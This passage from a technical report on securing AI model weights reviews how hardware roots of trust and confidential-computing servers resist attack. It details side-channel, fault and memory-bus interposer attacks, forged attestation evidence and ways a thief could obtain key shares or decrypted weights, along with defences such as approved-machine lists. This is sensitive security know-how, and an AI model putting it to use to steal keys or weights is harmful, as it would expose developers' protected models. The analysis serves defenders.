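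Caliptra's threat model includes both, as long as the attacker doesn't open the chip's package. But CHIPS Alliance lists countermeasures only as a "strong recommendation", and it leaves the physical layout, analog circuits and certification to the company that makes the chip. Two chips built from the same Caliptra source code can therefore differ in how well they resist these attacks.

OpenTitan's published code includes many defenses against faults. Its startup code repeats important checks and represents "true" and "false" as 1,849 and 468 instead of 1 and 0 (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, *Mjolnir*, 2026). These numbers differ in eight binary digits, so flipping one bit can't turn a refusal into an approval. OpenTitan's partners also had a laboratory carry out attacks on chips with opened packages, a type of attack that Caliptra's threat model excludes.

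### NCC Group's audit of Caliptra's code

In August and September 2023, two consultants from the security company NCC Group spent 30 person-days examining Caliptra's firmware for Microsoft. They read source code and didn't test a chip. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) lists 26 findings, two of them high-risk and none critical. By mid-October, the Caliptra team had fixed 25 and accepted the risk of the remaining minor one.

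One of the high-risk flaws was in the startup code. A malicious component elsewhere on the host chip could make Caliptra check a clean firmware image and then load a malicious one. This would have been serious for a share holder, because malicious firmware could read any share outside the key vault. The other high-risk flaw could make Caliptra sign an attestation with a different key from the one it had just certified. A verifier would reject that attestation, so this flaw threatened availability more than secrecy. Several less serious flaws allowed an attacker only to disrupt service.

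The auditors were more worried about fault attacks. Caliptra's only defense was software that added random delays and counted function calls to detect skipped ones. This software covered parts of the permanent startup code, but it didn't protect the reading of values from fuses and registers or the main firmware, where a program for holding shares would run. Kisliakov and colleagues compared adding such defenses one at a time to "whack-a-mole" and recommended hardware sensors that detect abnormal voltage or timing. A developer should ask the maker of a Caliptra chip whether the chip has these sensors.

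NCC Group's *Public Report Caliptra Security Assessment* describes an audit under OCP SAFE, the Open Compute Project's review program. Such reviews usually make less information public than this one did. According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026), the customer gets a confidential full report, and only a signed short form is meant for publication. Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness* states that manufacturers must pass a trademark audit before they can claim to use Caliptra, and that many combine it with an OCP SAFE review. A developer buying chips to hold key shares should ask for the full report and check which version it covers.

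### New bugs in 2026

An audit covers the code as it stood on one date. Between April and October 2026, Caliptra's maintainers fixed 34 security-relevant bugs that were present in the core firmware of version 2.1. One bug let unprivileged programs on the host chip issue certain commands reserved for privileged ones. Such a program could stop Caliptra from working or misuse Caliptra's ability to copy memory. Whether the program could have reached a key share would depend on where the firmware stored the share.

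MacDonald and colleagues used these 34 bugs to test Mjolnir, a system of AI agents that read the code alongside the project's threat model and write tests to demonstrate flaws. With the better of two AI models, it found 17 of them. Mjolnir also found new bugs, and maintainers confirmed 64 findings in Caliptra, OpenTitan and a related firmware project. Eight of these were in OpenTitan, including five in the circuit design. There were fewer than 64 separate bugs, because 37 of the findings came from repeated scans of the same Caliptra firmware.

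The findings include missing safeguards and threats to availability as well as ways to steal secrets. When Caliptra's reviewers labeled the same 56 findings, they agreed only about half the time, largely because one of them gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit a bug by itself. MacDonald and colleagues are withholding details until the projects fix the bugs, so outsiders can't yet tell whether any would expose a key share. The tests ran on software models and simulated circuits, not on real chips.

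A manufacturer can fix flaws in firmware with an update, but it can't fix flaws in the circuit or permanent startup code of chips already made. A clean scan is weak evidence of safety because even the better model missed half of the known bugs.

### Power analysis of Adams Bridge

Adams Bridge is Caliptra's engine for post-quantum cryptography. According to *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026), the first version handled only ML-DSA, a signature standard, and the second added ML-KEM.

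Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, in *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*, attacked an early version that had no side-channel protection and was not claimed to have any. They loaded the design onto an FPGA, a programmable chip that can imitate other circuits, and recorded its power use during 10,000 signatures on known messages. From these recordings they recovered parts of the signing key, and the same method could in principle recover the rest.

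Caliptra starts in under 200 milliseconds, so even if each of the ten thousand recordings required a restart, the restarts would take only about half an hour. A finished chip would be harder to attack, because its other circuits add electrical noise and Caliptra runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

The designers responded with two protections. Masking splits each secret value inside the circuit into random parts, much like an XOR split, so that no single part reveals the value. Shuffling randomizes the order of the calculations. Masking is expensive: Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut, in *Adam’s Bridge Side-Channel Protection*, report that the masked design takes up six times the area and signs 37 percent more slowly. They therefore masked one multiplication step and the first stage of the step after it, and only shuffled the later stages. (Emre Karabulut, the Microsoft engineer,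 and Merve Karabulut, who worked on the attack, are different people.)

The designers tested these two steps on an FPGA and found no significant leakage in a million recordings. *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim for the engine's "critical datapaths". But a thief can attack whichever part leaks most, including parts these tests didn't cover.

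Saarinen (2025), in *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks*, simulated the whole signing operation on the protected first version. In 11,000 simulated signatures, the circuit's activity clearly depended on the secret key. The largest leak came at the beginning, when the engine loads the key without masking, and the masked parts had smaller leaks. Saarinen didn't recover a key and suggested that the engine might be hard to attack in practice because it processes many bits at once. A simulation has none of the noise of a real chip, so it is better at locating leaks than at showing how many recordings a thief would need.

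Saarinen also found that the engine's output could make an invalid signature of a certain form look valid unless the firmware made an extra check. The Caliptra team had added this check in March 2025 and agreed to document it. Saarinen thought a fault attack might skip the check but couldn't test this because the firmware was unfinished. If the attack worked, a thief could load malicious firmware, which would endanger a key share held in ordinary memory.

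In *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware*, Iskander and Kirah (2026) question the shuffling because each shuffled layer has only 64 possible orders, far fewer than a fully random arrangement would have. They also found leakage in simulations, but the period they examined included both the masked stage and an unmasked one, so the source is unclear. They recovered no key from the design, and the latest version of their paper withdraws or corrects many earlier claims. Their work is a good reason to test real chips, but it is not evidence that anyone can break one.

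The ML-KEM part matters more directly for key shares, because a thief with a holder's ML-KEM private key could decrypt a share on its way to that holder. Iskander and Kirah (2026) checked one ML-KEM module mathematically in *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware*. Of 363 wires that a first check flagged as possible leaks, they proved 198 safe and left 165 unconfirmed candidates for the designers to examine. Even if one of these wires leaked the ML-KEM key, the combined exchange with P-384 would still protect the share.

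Faster and smaller masking might let the designers protect more of the engine. *Drop-In Masked Modular Reduction for ML-DSA* (Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, 2026) proposes replacing one masked component with a version that is 12 times as fast and uses 87 percent less of the FPGA's basic logic.

The clearest danger these studies found is the theft of a signing key. None of them measured a manufactured Caliptra chip or tested the AES and elliptic-curve engines, which would do the calculations with a key share.

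### What a thief could do with a signing key

Suppose a thief extracts holder 3's signing key while the developer is setting up the holders. The thief can sign a statement that appears to come from a genuine chip with approved firmware and attach their own encryption key. If the developer accepts the statement, holder 3's share will be encrypted with the thief's key, so the thief can read it. The same attack works whenever the developer generates a new long-term secret and sends out new shares.

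An impostor gains less from a refresh that adds zero. In the earlier example, holder 3's share changed from 9 to 13 when it received an update of 21. An impostor who received the update couldn't calculate the new share without knowing the old one. But an impostor who had already copied the 9 could add 21 and get 13, so the refresh would fail to make the stolen share useless. If the real holder 3 missed its update, that could expose the fraud, so the developer should check after each refresh that every holder still works.

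Some stolen keys stay dangerous longer than others. A firmware update replaces Caliptra's runtime key, so a stolen runtime key becomes useless if the developer also stops accepting the old firmware. The manufacturer's identity key, IDevID, never changes. CHIPS Alliance therefore warns owners who have recorded a chip's LDevID, which includes the owner's random bytes, not to accept a different one just because IDevID has signed it. Caliptra has no general service for revoking LDevID certificates, so owners should keep their own list of accepted ones.

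Since version 2.0, Caliptra has signed its certificates with both P-384 and ML-DSA. If a developer checks both signatures, the thief must steal two keys. But if someone breaks P-384 mathematically, only the ML-DSA key will still offer protection, and leaks from Adams Bridge will matter more.

### Fraunhofer AISEC's tests of OpenTitan chips

OpenTitan has the stronger physical evidence, because Fraunhofer AISEC tested actual chips, including engineering samples and production units. The team assumed an attacker with physical access and advanced equipment. They exposed the silicon with acid and precision milling, then located important circuits by the faint light they emit. They tried side-channel attacks and used lasers and electromagnetic pulses to cause faults. The targets included the main processor, the memory, the cryptographic engines and OTBN, the second processor for large-number arithmetic.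 LowRISC supplied expertise and special test firmware, which probably made the tests more demanding than an outsider's attack.

These components would store a key share and compute with it, so a successful attack could expose the share. But Fraunhofer AISEC's public account doesn't specify which attacks succeeded, how many recordings they needed or how long they took. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* mentions several hardening measures that will benefit future chips, which suggests that the team found things to improve. It is unclear how many of these improvements firmware can bring to chips already sold. Fraunhofer AISEC describes its laboratory as certified to EAL7, the highest level of the Common Criteria security standard, but that certificate doesn't cover OpenTitan.

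The results may not apply to every use of the chip. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Big Number (OTBN) Accelerator Hardware Extensions for Post-Quantum Cryptography* explains that the first production chips can run post-quantum algorithms on the main processor, but recommends OTBN whenever side-channel resistance matters. A developer who wants the chip to receive key shares protected by ML-KEM should therefore ask which processor runs ML-KEM and whether anyone has tested that software for side-channel leaks.

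### What an open design proves

Microsoft argues that an open design gives customers more assurance because independent reviewers, companies that do mathematical verification and academic researchers can all examine it. Adams Bridge supports this argument, since Saarinen could simulate the complete circuit without the manufacturer's permission and other researchers could load it onto an FPGA. *SYNFI* (2022) points out that a company installing a closed chip has to trust the manufacturer.

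Attackers can read an open design too. Mjolnir's code is public and each scan costs between about $8 and $180, so a well-funded thief could run many scans and keep the results secret. Openness therefore helps defenders most when they look for bugs before manufacturing and install updates quickly. MacDonald and colleagues report that three root-of-trust projects already use Mjolnir to check proposed changes, and that it examined more than 800 changes in four months.

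Openness also doesn't prove that a particular chip matches the reviewed design. The manufacturer might have used an older version, made a mistake when connecting Caliptra to the rest of the chip, or added a hidden circuit. Attestation can't settle this, because the signed statement comes from the chip being checked. Outsiders can check firmware with reproducible builds, but they have no comparably easy way to check a finished circuit. Even an exact copy of the published logic may leak secrets in a new way through its power use, which also depends on the physical layout.

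An open design is still worth having, because a reviewed design is less likely to contain an undiscovered mistake that affects every chip. To guard against manufacturing problems, a developer can buy holders from different manufacturers and pay a laboratory to test a few random chips from each delivery. These tests would be good at finding leaks that all the chips share, but they could easily miss a single chip that someone had altered on its way to the developer.

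## Attacks on the machine that receives the key

Even a perfect share holder can't protect the weight key or the decrypted weights once it has sent its share. A genuine recipient running approved software can leak the key or the weights to someone who controls the server around it, or an attacker can forge attestation evidence so that honest holders send their shares to an impostor. Since 2025, researchers have demonstrated both kinds of attack, one of them with $159 worth of parts.

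### Where the weights are in plaintext

The table follows the key and the weights through a recipient with its confidential-computing features switched on.

| Place | Protection | What is in plaintext |
|---|---|---|
| Processor cores and caches | Isolation from other software | The key and any weights in use |
| Processor memory | Encryption, but no check that the data is current | Nothing, though an observer can see when a value recurs |
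| Link to the GPUs | Encryption | Nothing |
| GPU memory | Access rules; encryption depends on the GPU | The weights, if the memory is unencrypted |
| Links between GPUs | Encryption on newer GPUs; exclusive use on older ones | On older GPUs, whatever the GPUs exchange |
| Serving software | None against its own bugs | The key during loading, then the weights |

NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 holds the weights in plaintext in the GPU's own memory. To protect them, NVIDIA relies on access rules that block the host and on the difficulty of probing memory chips inside the GPU's package. But *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes the GPU evidence in its system, which includes H100s, as confirming that memory encryption is on. A developer should ask NVIDIA whether the exact GPU model they plan to use encrypts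 its memory.

A large model also needs several GPUs, which exchange data over fast links. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) explains that Hopper's multi-GPU mode assigns a whole group of GPUs to one customer and treats the links between them as private. On the newer Blackwell B300, several customers can share the switches that connect the GPUs, and the host still runs the software that manages those switches. A customer can check the processor's evidence, the GPUs' security mode and the health of the links as seen from the virtual machine, but must trust that the design can withstand a malicious host.

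There is more published evidence about the speed of these systems than about their security. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured a server with eight B200 GPUs running production models, and explicitly assumed that the security guarantee held. *PAGE404* (2026) tested isolation on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU. It broke the separation between customers who share one GPU, although its reviewers noted that it didn't recover a language model's inputs or outputs. A developer can avoid this risk by not sharing GPUs.

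Hardware isolation doesn't help if the approved software leaks the weights. An intruder who exploits a bug in the serving program can read whatever the program can read. The host can sometimes supply malicious code itself. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes an attack called BadAML, in which the host hides code in the hardware description that every virtual machine reads at startup. The operating system runs this code with access to the machine's private memory. Startup evidence reveals this code only if it covers the hardware description and the verifier knows what that description should contain.

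### Attacks on the memory bus

Server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address gives the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. An observer can't read the value but can see when it recurs. In some cryptographic code, the secret key determines which values are reread, so the pattern of repeats can reveal that key. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's older enclaves for PCs avoided deterministic encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel changed the method to support one terabyte on servers.

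An attacker can see the encrypted traffic by fitting an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Researchers published two such attacks on DDR4, an older generation of server memory, in the autumn of 2025. WireTap monitored the traffic and, according to SecurityWeek, took no more than 45 minutes to extract the key that an Intel SGX machine uses to sign attestation evidence. Battering RAM instead redirected memory accesses, so that the attacker could corrupt protected data or restore old data. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost about $1,000 for WireTap and less than $50 for Battering RAM.

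TEE.fail extended the first method to DDR5, the current generation of memory. Earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. They extracted a signing key from an Intel server that had Intel's highest trust status, and used it to forge SGX and TDX evidence for software running outside any enclave. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and a language model's user interface that they ran without protection still passed the GPU check.

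One of their results shows how a genuine recipient could leak a weight key. Secret Network, a blockchain for private computation, gives each participating enclave the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted one enclave's private encryption key and used it to obtain the master key without forging any evidence. The recipient in the running example also has a private key for receiving its shares. A thief who had recorded both encrypted shares as they crossed the network would need only that private key to rebuild the weight key. Combining elliptic curves with ML-KEM would mean the thief had to extract two private keys, but both would be on the same machine.

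AMD's processors were vulnerable too. Its Zen 5 processors have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor but not from a device on the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on one of these processors.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, took advantage of the missing check that data is current. Their interposer makes the memory discard chosen writes, so the processor later reads old data and decrypts it normally. It costs $159 in parts, excluding development and assembly, and takes minutes to install. After that one visit, the attacker works entirely through software. On Intel TDX, the researchers obtained two results that matter for key release:

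- **Reading a genuine machine's memory.** They switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50 percent chance of success per attempt, and copied its memory in plaintext. The machine kept running and its attestation didn't change. This worked only in TDX's default memory-protection mode.
- **Disguising a false machine.** They replaced the recorded startup fingerprint of their own virtual machine with that of a trusted one. The processor then signed the false fingerprint with its real key. This also worked in TDX's stronger mode.

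These experiments mostly targeted keys, but encrypted memory may also leak the weights directly. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory.

### Attacks through software alone

A locked building offers less protection against a malicious administrator who can attack over the network. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) broke the attestation evidence of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They needed only control of the host and its stored firmware.

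AMD had designed these chips so that a flaw in old firmware wouldn't endanger evidence from newer firmware. Each chip has a secret root seed, and hashing it repeatedly gives a different secret for each firmware version. In simplified terms, version 20's secret is the result of 235 hashes, and version 21's is the result of 234. An attacker who breaks version 20 can hash its secret further to get the secrets for older versions, but can't reverse the hash to get the secret for version 21.

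This protection depends on the root seed staying secret. Shen and Qin used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor, then recovered the seed because the fuses that store it were weakly protected. An attacker who has the seed can sign evidence for any firmware version, including versions that fix the original flaw. The startup code that contains the flaw is permanent, so a malicious host can always go back to the vulnerable firmware.

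AMD issued a security brief about the first step. It replied that its internal expert saw no need to act on the theft of the seed, because the attack relied on a flaw already disclosed. This does little to reassure a share holder, because the forged evidence would falsely show the firmware as up to date. A developer can respond by refusing to release keys to Milan processors.

Two more attacks on AMD followed in the second half of 2026. *Mior* (2026) misdirects data inside the processor while the processor sets up its memory protections. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* recovers data, including data from confidential virtual machines, that remains in the processor's cache, where memory encryption no longer applies. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal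 Secrets* (2026) covered both in November.

The table compares the main attacks.

| Attack | Hardware | Access and equipment | Result | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Physical; about $1,000 | Signing key and forged evidence | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Physical; under $50 | Access to protected memory | Intel: out of scope |
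| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Physical; under $1,000 | Forged Intel evidence; private keys from Intel and AMD enclaves | Both: out of scope |
| Shen and Qin (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of host and firmware | Root seed and forged evidence | AMD: no action on the theft of the seed |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | One brief visit; $159 | On TDX, plaintext memory and forged fingerprints | Researchers notified both companies before publication |
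| Mior (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of host | Memory access and forged evidence | Researchers notified AMD |
| Skyfall (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Privileged software on host | Data from confidential virtual machines | AMD assigned a vulnerability number |

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its enclaves aren't meant to stop interposers, and lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no planned fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel said an update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory. A developer who buys a machine today to receive the key can therefore expect this weakness to last as long as the machine does.

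### Why a higher threshold doesn't stop forged evidence

Suppose a thief buys an Intel server, extracts its signing key and asks the three holders in the running example for their shares. Each holder sends a fresh nonce. The thief creates an encryption key, lists the approved software fingerprints, and signs both along with the nonce using the stolen key. Every check succeeds because the certificate leads back to Intel, the fingerprints match and the nonce is new. The holders encrypt their shares to the thief's key, and the thief rebuilds the weight key and decrypts a copied weight file.

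Raising the threshold from two holders to three, or to 17 of 32, only makes the thief send more requests, because the holders all check the same manufacturer's signature and evidence that satisfies one will satisfy the rest. If each holder instead had an independent 10 percent chance of accepting false evidence, two particular holders would both accept it only 1 percent of the time. Threshold decryption doesn't stop the thief either, because the holders would return their partial decryptions to the thief.

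Using devices of different makes doesn't help, as with the mixed set of holders described earlier, because they all rely on the signature of the recipient's processor maker. The GPUs supply a second company's signature, but TEE.fail showed that an attacker can borrow it from another computer. Placing the GPU evidence inside the processor's signed statement, as Patidar and colleagues do, doesn't solve the problem if the attacker can sign that statement.

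Patidar and colleagues, some of them Intel engineers, describe their system, Targon, a commercial service that rents out GPU servers belonging to anonymous owners. A key service releases the disk key for each virtual machine after checking its TDX evidence, so the key's secrecy depends on the signature on that evidence. They assume that an owner has full physical control of the server but can't forge attestation signatures. TEE.fail had already shown that an attacker with physical control can extract a signing key from an Intel server.

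An owner who did this could apparently sign the expected fingerprints outside any enclave and receive the disk key. Targon also ties each virtual machine to the internet address of its first successful attestation, but this owner would be using the correct address.

A related problem affects encrypted connections that include attestation evidence. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine. This seems to contradict the earlier advice to put the recipient's public key in its evidence. However, *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) argues that when the evidence covers such a key, the attacker must first steal the matching private key or the attestation signing key. The advice therefore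 holds only while both keys stay secret, and an interposer can expose them.

### Accepting only known machines

A holder can refuse evidence from any machine that isn't on a list. Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, does this with the identification number that Intel, AMD and Arm build into each processor:

1. The organization that runs the servers reads each processor's number from data that the manufacturer has signed.
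2. It issues its own certificate for that number.
3. Before releasing a secret, the verifier checks the usual attestation evidence.
4. It then checks that the number in the evidence matches a certificate from the organization.

Accepting only processors whose numbers are on an approved list stops an attacker who buys a server and extracts its signing key. The manufacturer's certificate ties each signing key to one processor, so the stolen key can sign valid attestations only for the attacker's own server, which isn't on the list. A processor keeps its number when a firmware update changes its signing key, so the organization doesn't have to issue new certificates after every update.

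The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests with Intel processors. It would also suit a small root of trust, since a list of twenty approved processors takes little space and rarely changes. A holder could store the list and leave the more complicated GPU checks to outside verifiers.

A list has three important gaps. First, an insider can attack a listed machine with an interposer or one of the software attacks. Second, a thief can extract a server's signing key during shipping and let the server continue to its owner, who adds it to the list. Sakurai suggests resetting the machine's attestation identity on arrival, which Intel supports for SGX. Third, manufacturers know the signing keys or the secrets used to derive them, so a thief who broke into a manufacturer could forge evidence for listed machines too.

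In Intel's version of this idea, Platform Ownership Endorsements, a server's owner signs a statement about the machine's identity. It covers only Intel processors. The essay from Ritual's engineer described it as unavailable, but according to Sakurai, Intel was distributing it with its attestation software by September 2026. AMD offers cloud providers a signing key that identifies the provider, but the chip receives that key through a channel that relies on its ordinary attestation key. On a Milan processor, Shen and Qin's attack would undermine both keys.

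According to the essay, Microsoft signs a statement that a confidential virtual machine is running in Azure, but Google had no equivalent for its ordinary confidential virtual machines. Someone could run Google's published startup firmware at home and produce evidence that looked the same as evidence from Google's cloud. Google was reportedly working on a fix, so a developer should check what each company currently offers before relying on either.

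For machines outside the large clouds, the Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a joint register of processors and their locations. Members send people to inspect the hardware and must approve each addition by majority vote. This is slower than one organization issuing its own certificates, but no single member can add a false machine. According to the essay, only the human inspections were in operation, and stronger electronic checks were still planned.

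The companies affected by TEE.fail and WireTap have moved in this direction. According to the essay, every network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to do so. Phala, a cloud service for enclaves, said that WireTap hadn't exposed its master key because only approved machines could hold it, and announced a move away from SGX.

### A separate chip on the recipient's board

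Holders could also require a signed statement from another security chip on the recipient's motherboard. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) proposed using a TPM for this. The confidential virtual machine's evidence authenticates the TPM's key, and the cloud provider certifies that the TPM belongs to one of its servers. Sakurai reports that the TPM takes about half a second to sign its statement, or 0.3 seconds if the cloud provides the TPM in software. Both take longer than looking up a processor's number, but far less time than loading a terabyte of weights.

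Caliptra or OpenTitan could also prove the identity of the machine that receives the key. Roots of trust are designed for this, and it would not require them to hold a share. It would also avoid a weakness that TEE.fail exploited, which is that Intel's attestation software uses its signing key in ordinary memory, protected only by the processor's encryption. Caliptra and OpenTitan's Earl Grey design process their keys inside the chip, so an interposer on the server's memory bus could not capture them.

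A separate OpenTitan chip has one advantage over a Caliptra block inside the recipient's own processor, because two signatures from different manufacturers are harder to forge than one. But the separate chip can't inspect the confidential virtual machine. The host passes messages to the chip, so a malicious host could have it sign an impostor's encryption key. The signature would then prove only that someone with control of a known server had taken part, which would keep out a thief using a server at home but not a dishonest administrator.

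The extra chip has its own flaws. Sakurai cites TPM-Fail, an earlier attack that extracted signing keys from some TPMs without physical access. The holders should therefore require both statements, so that an attacker can't succeed by exploiting a flaw in only one chip.

### Replacing the manufacturer's signing key

Two proposals would move trust from the manufacturer's key to a group of machines. One, a post on Secret Network's forum titled *Eliminating trust in Intel attestation key (AK)*, suggests splitting a new root key among n independent operators, any t of whom could use it together. An enclave would send its report to the group, which would sign it or create a signing key for that enclave. Verifiers would rely on the group's public key, recorded on a blockchain, instead of Intel's.

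A thief would then have to compromise t operators to steal the root key, and the group could stop signing for a compromised enclave without waiting for Intel. However, the operators still need a way to tell whether the original report is genuine, which the proposal doesn't include. If they check only Intel's signature, a thief with a stolen Intel key can get the group's signature too. The group protects against this only if it also checks something else, such as a list of known machines.

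Zhou and Yin, in *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, a draft on the forum of the blockchain company Flashbots, start from the assumption that attackers will break some enclaves. Their key service checks the manufacturer's evidence and then gives each application keys that change regularly. In simplified form:

key for this period = KDF(root key, application's fingerprint, period number)

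If an enclave appears compromised, the service stops sending it new keys. The enclave can still read data from earlier periods for which it kept the keys, but nothing encrypted later. This works well for a database that gains new records every day, but not for model weights, which stay the same.

Zhou and Yin also consider a dishonest software owner who approves a malicious update, copies the protected data and then restores the original program. They would require a public record of every change in who may receive keys. An AI developer could keep such a record for its list of approved recipients. The record wouldn't prevent a theft, but an insider would have trouble hiding a temporary change to the list.

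### Dividing the model and limiting sessions

A developer can encrypt different parts of the model under different keys, so that breaking into one machine exposes only part of the weights. Suppose eight servers each run one-eighth of the layers of a one-terabyte model, and each passes its intermediate results to the next. Each server needs the key to only its own 125 gigabytes, so a thief who breaks into one gets an eighth of the weights.

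The holders must then ensure that no machine receives more than one part. Without a list of known machines, an impostor with forged evidence could request all eight keys in turn. The servers would probably have the same hardware and software, so an attack on one might work on the others. A thief with seven parts might be able to train a replacement for the eighth at much lower cost than training the whole model. Dividing the model is most useful against an attack that requires a separate physical visit to each server.

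Short sessions help less, because an attacker can copy much or all of the model within one. Targon's machines present new evidence about every 72 minutes, and the service stops sending work to any that fail. In 72 minutes, a connection of one gigabit per second can carry 540 gigabytes, more than half of the example model. At ten gigabits per second, the whole model takes about 13 minutes. An insider could copy it to a local drive without using the network. A compromised machine can also keep passing the checks, as in the DDRop experiment, which left the victim's evidence unchanged.

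A limit on outgoing traffic would be more effective against a remote intruder. At ten megabits per second, copying one terabyte takes more than nine days, but the connection can carry about 600 two-kilobyte answers every second. A separate network device has to enforce the limit, because an intruder who controls the recipient could switch off a limit set in the recipient's own software.

### Why a new key can't recall the weights

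After learning that a recipient leaked the decrypted weights, the developer can remove that recipient from the approved list, replace the holders' shares, and encrypt the model under a new weight key. None of these steps affects the leaked copy, which is already in plaintext.

A thief can run copied weights on any suitable hardware, make more copies or sell them, all without approval from the holders of the key shares. A stolen password is different because a server checks it at each login and can refuse it. A new version of the model gets a new key, but if the developer made it by further training the old weights, the thief already has the result of most of the work.

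Changing the key can still help if the thief has the old key but hasn't yet copied the encrypted file. The developer must then re-encrypt the file and delete every old copy, including those in backups and caches, before the thief reaches one.
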